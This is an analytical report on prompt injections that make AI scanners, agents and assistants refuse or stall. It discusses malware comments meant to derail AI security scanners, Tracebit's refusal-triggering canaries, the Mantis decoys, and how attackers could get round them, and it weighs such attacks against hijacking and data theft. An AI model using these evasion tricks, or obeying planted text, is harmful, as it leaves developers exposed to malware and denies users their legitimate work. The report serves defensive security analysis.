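In June 2026, the security companies Socket and Endor Labs disclosed malicious Python packages that attackers had placed among software libraries for biology to steal developers' passwords and keys. *A JavaScript Comment That Made AI Security Scanners Give Up on Analysis* (2026) reports that the malicious program included 99 lines of comments, which have no effect when the program runs, on subjects that AI models refuse to discuss. A model asked to inspect the file might therefore refuse before it reached the harmful code. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look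 away* (Cohen, 2026), published the same month, describes this technique in a sample of Shai-Hulud, malware that spreads through JavaScript packages. Socket found another JavaScript package that combined such comments with large amounts of filler to flood the model's context.

How well this works depends on how the scanner is built. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an assessment that the text can derail weak scanners, which feed the start of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted. Tom's Hardware reports Socket's remark that other methods still work, including searching for known patterns, parsing the code and running it in an isolated test environment, though the malware reportedly erases itself if it detects such an environment.

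Researchers found these packages, so the text did not hide them from every tool. The known cases can't show how often the text succeeds, because a package that escaped every scanner would not appear in any report. A scanner's operator can treat a refusal as a reason to inspect a package more closely, since ordinary software seldom contains text that triggers one.

In early tests by Cloudflare (2026), a different kind of text backfired in a similar way. The company put false assurances of safety into code snippets of about 2,000 tokens, and most models outside the frontier group became more suspicious. Because the snippets were short, the tests don't show what happens when an attacker scatters the claims through a large program.

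### Context bombs

Tracebit, a security company, sells canaries, which are decoy passwords, files and other resources that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. Its *Context Bombs* (2026) describes canaries that also contain a short text designed to make an AI intruder refuse to continue. The company credits the idea to malware authors who had used such text against scanners.

The researchers built an Amazon Web Services account with about 300 resources, made it look like a company's production system, and left in mistakes that opened ten attack paths. Each agent received a low-level access key and instructions to act as an authorised tester, explore everything and do as much as possible without destroying anything. The researchers compared how agents behaved when the account contained no decoys and when it contained one decoy secret whose value was the planted text. The agents received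 no warning in either case.

The 152 runs gave these results:

| Model | Outcome | No decoy | Decoy with planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any attack path | 90% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Any attack path | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any attack path | 80% | 22% |
| All five | Administrator access | 57% | 5% |
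| All five | Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| All five | Any attack path | 91% | 15% |

An agent could still complete a minor attack before it found the decoy. The more serious attacks required more exploration, which usually led the agent to the decoy. Every run that completed an attack path also set off the alarm.

Strings about sensitive biological topics worked best on the two American models, and Chinese-language strings about politically sensitive topics worked best on the three Chinese models. Finding strings that worked took many attempts. Text that makes a model refuse when it is the whole prompt usually fails once an agent has read tens of thousands of tokens. Tracebit therefore screened candidates on agents in a smaller simulated account and used only the best ones in the full test.

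The effect is large, but the test has several weaknesses. Tracebit sells the product and ran the test. If it divided the runs evenly, each model had about 15 in each condition, and no successes in 15 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 18 per cent. Tracebit also dropped runs that failed for unrelated reasons, such as an unavailable model. Because the planted text is meant to produce errors, Tracebit had to judge which failures were unrelated.

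A further comparison, with a decoy that contained a harmless value, would show how much of the effect comes from the text. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026), a post on Tracebit's blog, mentions an earlier study in which just warning agents that they might face deception made them less dangerous. A suspicious-looking decoy could have a similar but weaker effect, although that seems unlikely to explain a fall from 57 to 5 per cent.

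Attackers can also adapt. Tracebit has published its strings, so an attacker's software could search for and delete them before the model reads the result. Encoding the text makes this harder, and early tests suggest that encoded versions still work about 90 per cent of the time. The software could also restart the agent after a refusal and skip that secret. Tracebit has not tested models stripped of their safety training. It tested the Chinese models through Chinese providers, and in its illustration the run ends with an error message from DeepSeek's service. If a provider's filter causes the stop, an attacker could avoid it by running an open version of the model elsewhere.

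A company's own agents can read the decoy too. Tracebit argues that an agent fixing a fault will usually read only the secret it needs, while an intruder lists them all. But a security audit may also have to read every secret. Tracebit also suggests choosing text that affects models the company doesn't use, though an attacker may use the same model as the company.

Researchers had proposed related traps before. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents Mantis, which runs decoy services and puts injections into their replies. One version keeps the hostile agent busy in an endless set of folders, which is an availability attack in form. Another tries to take over the attacker's machine, which goes much further because that machine may belong to another victim. The paper reports over 95 per cent effectiveness against automated attacks in its own experiments.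 *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) also proposes defences that a network's owner can plant in advance for hostile agents to find.

### When the same text is a defence

The text in the malicious packages and the text in Tracebit's canaries both work by making an AI system refuse to continue. When a scanner has permission to inspect a package, its refusal leaves a developer exposed. A canary that stops an intruder protects the company's secrets without harming availability, which concerns only legitimate users. But if the company's own auditing agent reads the same canary and stops, the text has caused an outage, even though the company planted it as a defence.

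It is therefore impossible to tell from the wording alone whether an injection is an attack. Khodayari and colleagues call disruption offensive and data protection defensive, but at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts in their survey appear in both categories. Some owners ask for random numbers and forbid AI training in the same message. Unit 42's article on injections opens with a note instructing AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. That note is also web page text meant to change what a model does, but it protects the person using the agent.

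A site owner who wants to stop assistants from summarising a page is a harder case. Suppose a recipe site earns money from advertisements, which people don't see when they read a summary. The owner can decide what to publish and to whom. But the user is allowed to read the page, and the assistant is reading it for that user. The owner has several options:

| What the owner does | What the user experiences | Is it an availability attack? |
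|---|---|---|
| Blocks AI readers at the server | The assistant says it can't open the page | No, the owner withholds only the page |
| States openly that assistants should not summarise it | The assistant can comply and explain why | No, it is a request |
| Hides text that sets off a safety refusal | A refusal with a false or missing reason | Yes, if it stops the user's assistant |
| Sends the assistant to an endless page | A delay, a higher bill or no answer | Yes, it uses up someone else's resources |

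The owner's rights cover the recipe, not the rest of the user's request. If the assistant is comparing five recipes and hidden text on one page makes it refuse, the user also loses the other four, whose owners may have been happy to have them included. An assistant that can leave out one page and tell the user would respect the owner's wish and still compare the other four.

The owner's case is stronger against a company that copies the whole site to train a model and ignores a notice to stay away. Khodayari and colleagues cite evidence that AI agents do not consistently obey robots.txt, the file that lists a site's rules for automated visitors. An owner whose notice has failed has few cheap alternatives. But hidden text affects any system that reads it, including an assistant working for a single reader, perhaps one who is blind and needs the page read aloud. It also rarely works, judging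 by the 1.6 per cent in the survey's tests. Khodayari and colleagues call instead for a standard way to state access rules that machines can read and sites can enforce.

Someone who adds such text to another person's site has no comparable claim. About a fifth of the injections in the survey were in material from outside contributors, such as job advertisements, and a small share came from comments and other user posts. An employer can reasonably set conditions for answering its own advertisement, but a commenter who makes assistants refuse to read a whole forum interferes with the forum's owner and its readers.

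## Seriousness compared with hijacking and data theft

An accountant's agent reads incoming email, files invoices and prepares payments. A stranger sends an invoice with hidden text. If the text makes the agent stop processing the inbox, the accountant loses a morning. If it makes the agent change the account number on a payment, a client loses £8,000. If it makes the agent forward the payroll file, everyone on the payroll permanently loses some privacy. All three attacks exploit the same weakness, but they do very different amounts of damage.

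Hijacking means making an agent carry out the attacker's task, and data theft means making it disclose information. The two overlap because the attacker's task may be to forward a file. In this comparison, an attack counts as data theft if the disclosure causes the harm.

### Six criteria

| | Denial of service | Hijacking | Data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Lost time, missing answers or a higher bill, and more if the work is urgent | Anything the agent has permission to do | Depends on how sensitive the data is |
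| People affected | One user, or everyone who shares the document, quota or hardware | The user and anyone the agent's action reaches | Everyone the data describes, including people who never used the assistant |
| Reversibility | Service returns when the operator removes the text, but missed deadlines stay missed | A calendar entry is easy to reverse, a payment or deletion may not be | Nobody can recall a copy |
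| Detectability | An outage is obvious but its cause is not, and extra reasoning may show only in the bill | The action usually leaves a record, if someone reads it | Often no visible sign |
| Ease of attack | The model only has to read the text | The agent also needs a tool that can do damage | The agent needs private data and a way to send it out |
| Gain to the attacker | Usually indirect | Money, access or control | Data to use, sell or threaten to publish |

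Denial of service looks milder on most of these criteria, but it is the easiest of the three to carry out. An assistant with no tools or private data can't make payments or leak anything, but an injection can still make it refuse to answer or spend an hour on an irrelevant Sudoku. The Phantom experiments also showed that refusal is easier to trigger than insults or threats.

OWASP's advice for 2026, quoted in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), is to assume that someone will fool the model and to build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks". In practice, that means giving an agent few permissions and asking a person to confirm risky actions. These measures work well against hijacking and data theft but do much less against denial of service, because the attack interrupts the model's own work, which removing permissions doesn't prevent. If companies restrict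 their agents more tightly, denial of service will probably make up a larger share of the remaining harm.

### The case for ranking it lower

The usual case for treating availability attacks as the least serious of the three rests on four premises:

1. The loss is bounded. A spending cap or a time limit sets a maximum.
2. Someone notices. A service that stops working attracts complaints.
3. The operator can undo it. Once the planted text is gone, the service works as before.
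4. Attackers gain little. Nobody can sell wasted tokens.

Each premise limits a different part of the expected loss. The first limits the victim's loss per hour, the second the number of hours, the third the damage that remains afterwards, and the fourth the number of attacks. If a shop loses £40 of sales for every hour its assistant is down, notices after five hours and suffers two attacks a year, it loses £400 a year, and one leaked customer list could easily cost more than that.

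Because these quantities multiply, one badly wrong assumption can overturn the conclusion. If the shop took 50 days to notice instead of five hours, with everything else the same, its loss would be 240 times as large.

### Shared quotas

The first premise is sound for direct spending, because an operator can cap losses at $100 a day. No comparable setting caps the harm from a leaked payroll file. Permissions limit which files the agent can leak, but not what a stranger does with a file afterwards.

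The bill is only part of the loss, however. When an attack exhausts a shared quota, the loss also depends on what else was using the account. If a customer chat and a fraud check on outgoing payments share an account, a spending cap chosen for the chat could stop the fraud check. The cap would limit the company's bill but not its losses from unchecked or delayed payments.

Reserving capacity for the fraud check mostly solves this problem, so the first premise holds for operators who have separated critical work from everything else. It is much weaker for a company that runs everything through one account, which is the simplest setup.

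### Attacks that nobody notices

Hidden reasoning is the obvious objection to the second premise, because a decoy problem may show up only in the bill.

The total damage is roughly the damage per day multiplied by the number of days before someone stops the attack. A company that normally spends $200,000 a month on models would lose about $13,000 if an attack tripled its bill for one day. An attack that added only 5 per cent could pass for ordinary growth and cost $120,000 over a year, nine times as much. An attacker who wants to cause a large loss may therefore do better with a small increase that goes unnoticed.

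Companies can easily miss the 5 per cent increase in cost. Jyotika Singh of Forcepoint, quoted by SC Media, points out that cost data never appears in the searches security teams run for stolen data or known injection patterns. A team might therefore not see the increase, even if it would investigate a single strange outgoing message.

Even when the reasoning is hidden, denial of service is no harder to detect than data theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the service running normally. Theft also does its damage in a moment, whereas inflated reasoning has to go unnoticed for months to cost a large company much money.

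Refusals can also go unnoticed. Someone who asks an assistant about a builder's reputation may be told that there isn't enough information, and hire the builder. If a blocker document has hidden a dozen complaints, the customer has lost a useful warning without knowing it existed. The assistant's operator might not notice either. The second premise is true of outages that stop a whole service, but much less true of attacks that suppress a single answer.

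### Work that can't wait

Restoring a service undoes the damage only if the delayed work is still worth doing. The answer to a question about where a film was shot is just as useful a day late, but an alert about a break-in may be worthless by then.

A security team might use an agent to sort alerts. The agent reads system logs, which contain text that intruders can influence, such as usernames, file names and web requests. If an intruder places a decoy problem in that text and the agent spends 40 minutes on it, the intruder can use that time to copy files. The team can restart the agent in seconds, but restarting it does not undo the copying, so the damage from this denial of service is as permanent as that from data theft.

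Robots are another exception. Steinberg and Gal found that prompts which kept robots from obeying false warnings also made them ignore most genuine ones, so preventing needless stops this way could lead to someone being injured.

The third premise also exaggerates the contrast with hijacking. If an agent adds a false meeting to someone's calendar, deleting the meeting takes a few seconds. A hijacked agent may also have written its message to the drafts folder, where the user can catch it. How reversible an attack is depends more on the task than on its category:

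| Use | Worst plausible outage | Worst plausible hijacking | Worst plausible theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film trivia assistant with no tools | Questions go unanswered | An offensive or false answer | The developer's instructions |
| Personal email agent | Replies go out late | A payment or message in the user's name | Years of private correspondence |
| Agent that sorts security alerts | A break-in continues unseen | The agent dismisses a genuine alert | Details of the company's network |
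| Robot working near people | It freezes while blocking someone's way out | It moves dangerously | Pictures of the inside of a home |

For the email agent, denial of service is clearly less serious than hijacking or data theft. For the trivia assistant, none of the attacks matters much. For the security agent, an outage and a hijacking have almost the same result, because in both cases nobody responds to the alert.

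### What attackers could want

The fourth premise is strongest for attackers who want money. A thief with a stolen API key can resell access to it, but the author of a decoy problem receives nothing when a stranger's model solves it. Extortion makes ordinary flooding profitable, because the attacker can stop the flood once the victim pays. Planted text is less suitable for extortion, because the attacker would have to draw attention to the text to make the threat believable, and the victim could then delete it.

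Other motives don't depend on selling anything:

- Sabotage. A rival or an angry former employee may want a company's assistant to fail in front of its customers.
- Suppression. Someone may want assistants to stop answering questions about a bad review or a criminal record.
- Distraction. An intruder may want the people or agents defending a network to be busy elsewhere.
- Evading analysis. The author of a malicious program may want an AI scanner to give up before it reaches the harmful part.

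Malware authors already do the last of these. The packages aimed at biology researchers were meant to steal passwords and keys, and the refusal was an easy way to protect the theft from inspection. Rating the refusal and the theft separately would make the refusal look trivial, even though it could decide whether the theft succeeds.

A refusal by a security tool should therefore be rated by what the tool was supposed to catch. A refusal by a recipe assistant rarely helps anyone do anything worse, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to it. The fourth premise is right about the many attackers who want quick money, but it doesn't cover those who benefit from the outage itself or use it to help commit another crime.

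### When a safety check stalls

When planted text stalls a guardrail, the application must either stop or carry on without the check. If it carries on, the stall becomes as serious as whatever attack then gets through.

Operators can easily underestimate the risk of processing payments without checks for a few minutes during a stall if they rely on the usual fraud rate, which might be one payment in 10,000. If an attacker caused the stall, the attacker also chose when it happened and probably has a fraudulent payment ready.

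When the check fails, the application could hold back only the actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, and still let the agent read files and write drafts. Users would wait for some actions but could get on with the rest of their work.

Even a detector that works perfectly creates a similar problem if the agent abandons its whole task whenever the detector finds an injection. Anyone who can write an obvious injection can then stop the agent, without needing to fool the model. The agent can avoid this by removing the suspicious document and continuing with the others, unless the task depends on that document. In the accountant's case, the agent could process the rest of the inbox and set the strange invoice aside for a person to check.

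### A worked CVSS score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 adds one number for how easy the attack is to another for how much damage it does. For an attack over a network that needs no special conditions, no account and no action by the victim, the first number is:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

If the damage stays within the system that has the flaw, the second number is:

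6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

*C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 for a high loss (called "full" below), 0.22 for a low one ("partial") and 0 for none. With full loss of availability and no other damage, the second number is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The sum is 7.48, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5. Full loss of confidentiality alone gives the same result, because the formula treats the three properties alike.

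| Damage | Score |
|---|---|
| Partial loss of availability | 5.3 |
| Full loss of availability | 7.5 |
| Full loss of confidentiality | 7.5 |
| Full loss of confidentiality and integrity | 9.1 |
| Full loss of all three | 9.8 |

CVSS therefore doesn't rank availability below confidentiality. Scores differ in practice because of how much of each property an attack destroys. A blocker document that suppresses one answer, or a decoy that slows replies, causes a partial loss and scores 5.3. A leak of only some data still counts as a full loss if the consequences are direct and serious, as with an administrator's password. A partial outage can count as a full loss for the same reason, so an analyst could justify 7.5 for the stalled security agent.

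The score also depends on whether the victim has to do something. If a person must open the poisoned page and ask about it, the last 0.85 in the first formula becomes 0.62. Full loss of either property then scores 6.5, and partial loss scores 4.3. The higher scores apply to an agent that reads every incoming email on a schedule, because the victim doesn't have to do anything.

The score leaves out several of the six criteria, including how many people are affected, how long the damage lasts, whether anyone notices, and what the attacker gains. It also leaves out financial cost. If a decoy problem made a reply cost 18 times as much but delayed it too little to matter, an analyst could reasonably enter no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the score would be 0 regardless of the added cost.

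An organisation can use the environmental metrics in CVSS to adjust a score to its own circumstances. If availability is especially important to a hospital, the formula multiplies the availability weight of 0.56 by 1.5, which raises the score for a full loss of availability from 7.5 to 9.3. If availability matters little, the multiplier is 0.5 and the score falls to 5.7. The software supplier can't make this adjustment for every customer, so a hospital that relies on the base score may give an outage too low a priority.

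### OWASP's 2026 ranking

OWASP's list of the ten main risks to language model applications reflects what people in the field consider most important. According to Respan (2026), its category for excessive resource use, Unbounded Consumption, ranked fourth in 2023 (as Model Denial of Service), tenth in 2025 and sixth in 2026. The rise from tenth to sixth was the biggest on the 2026 list, but prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure stayed first and second.

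For the first time, OWASP also used records of real incidents in its ranking. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. The incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and a vote by practitioners for the rest. Help Net Security attributes the rise of Unbounded Consumption to the practitioners, who now worry more about exhausted resources and budgets. The new rank is therefore better evidence that practitioners are worried than that attacks have increased.

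Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but by recorded incidents alone it would not have made the top ten. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which organisations work so hard to block injections that few successful ones reach a public database. This may be true, but the number could also be low because injections seldom succeed, or because whoever recorded an incident noted the leaked data and not the injection that caused the leak.

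OWASP can't have simply taken a weighted average of the two rankings. Prompt injection would then have averaged at least 3.5 (three quarters of first place plus a quarter of eleventh or lower). Invicti says the vote and the records fully agreed on disclosure, so if it came second in both, it would have averaged 2 and finished ahead of prompt injection. OWASP may have averaged scores in which prompt injection had a large lead among the voters, or its editors may have made the final decision themselves.

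The list also mixes causes with results. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes a diagram in which OWASP arranges the risks in three rings:

- Entry points: prompt injection, the supply chain and poisoned data or models.
- Weaknesses that spread or amplify an attack, such as giving an agent too much freedom to act.
- Final effects: leaked data, excessive consumption and misinformation.

A decoy problem in a web page uses prompt injection, which OWASP ranks first, to cause excessive consumption, which it ranks sixth. Comparing those two ranks makes little sense, because one is for the method of attack and the other is for its effect. The ranks of the effects are easier to compare, with disclosure second, consumption sixth and misinformation seventh. Hijacking has no category of its own. The closest is Excessive Agency, which covers agents with too many permissions or too much freedom,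 and it rose from sixth to third. On this reading, OWASP's order agrees with the usual view that hijacking and data theft matter more than denial of service.

Unbounded Consumption only partly matches the attacks compared here. It also covers stolen credentials, costly prompts that the attacker sends directly and, according to SC Media, copying a model by sending it huge numbers of queries. But it doesn't obviously cover a blocker document or an empty reply, since these often use fewer tokens than a normal answer. A company that followed this part of the list closely could set excellent spending limits without testing whether a planted document makes its assistant refuse.

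### NIST, MITRE and bug bounties

The NIST taxonomy doesn't rank attacks on availability against attacks on integrity or privacy. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, doesn't order its techniques by severity either, so an entry shows only that its editors recognise the attack. ATLAS lists denial of service and "cost harvesting" (driving up the victim's costs) among the ways to do damage, and puts data theft in a separate category.

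Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, come closer to a ranking because they attach prices. In October 2025, Google published the following base rewards for its flagship AI products:

| Flaw | Base reward |
|---|---|
| Making the product take harmful actions in a user's account | $20,000 |
| Leaking a user's sensitive data | $15,000 |
| Denying service to another user | $500 |

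Google thus offered 40 times as much for hijacking, and 30 times as much for data theft, as for denial of service. Differences this large suggest that Google considers denial of service much less serious, but the ratios don't measure harm exactly. A company may also pay more for flaws that are hard to find, and high rewards for an easy attack, such as making a model refuse, would attract a flood of reports.

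Microsoft and OpenAI forbid denial-of-service testing in their bug bounty programmes. This rule is weak evidence about how serious the flaws are, because it protects customers from researchers overloading a live service. It also makes less sense for planted text, which a researcher can often test on a private document in a single account. The rule may discourage researchers from looking for these flaws, since they can't expect payment and may fear breaking the rules.

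### Evidence of attackers' interest

In July 2026, the security company Bitsight reported 275 mentions on the dark web of "token torching", or deliberately using up someone else's tokens, but found no confirmed case. A mention may be a joke, a copied news story or an advertisement for a tool that doesn't work, and one message reposted 50 times can count as 50 mentions. The figure shows that people have heard of the idea. Forcepoint also told SC Media that it had not seen a real example of the attack it simulated.

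In the web survey by Khodayari and colleagues, injections meant to disrupt AI systems far outnumbered those meant to steal data. That comparison exaggerates attackers' interest in denial of service, because many of the disruptive injections seem to come from site owners who don't want AI systems reading their pages. It also probably understates interest in theft, because someone who wants a particular company's files has more reason to email an injection to its staff than to put it on a public page, where researchers surveying the web can find it.

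Data theft through injection has a longer record of demonstrations on products that hold private data. In 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let an email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak information from a user's files and messages without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed it and said no customers had been affected. Rehberger and Radware demonstrated thefts from ChatGPT. Much of the public evidence for this kind of theft also comes from researchers, so the contrast with denial of service is smaller than it first appears.

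The stronger reason to expect more theft is that stolen data already has buyers. Criminals resell passwords and API keys, so an attacker who steals them through injection can earn money immediately. An attacker who can only waste tokens still has to find someone willing to pay to raise a rival's bill.

The lack of confirmed token torching is only weak evidence that it is rare, because victims may not recognise it. If each attack had a 2 per cent chance of ending in a public report, 148 attacks would still have about a 5 per cent chance of producing none. Zhang (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, calls this an emerging area of research, so few people may have been looking for cases. But a company whose assistant stopped working for days would investigate, and it could find a planted document fairly easily by removing documents one at a time. The lack of reports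 is therefore stronger evidence against attacks that cause long outages than against attacks that only inflate bills.
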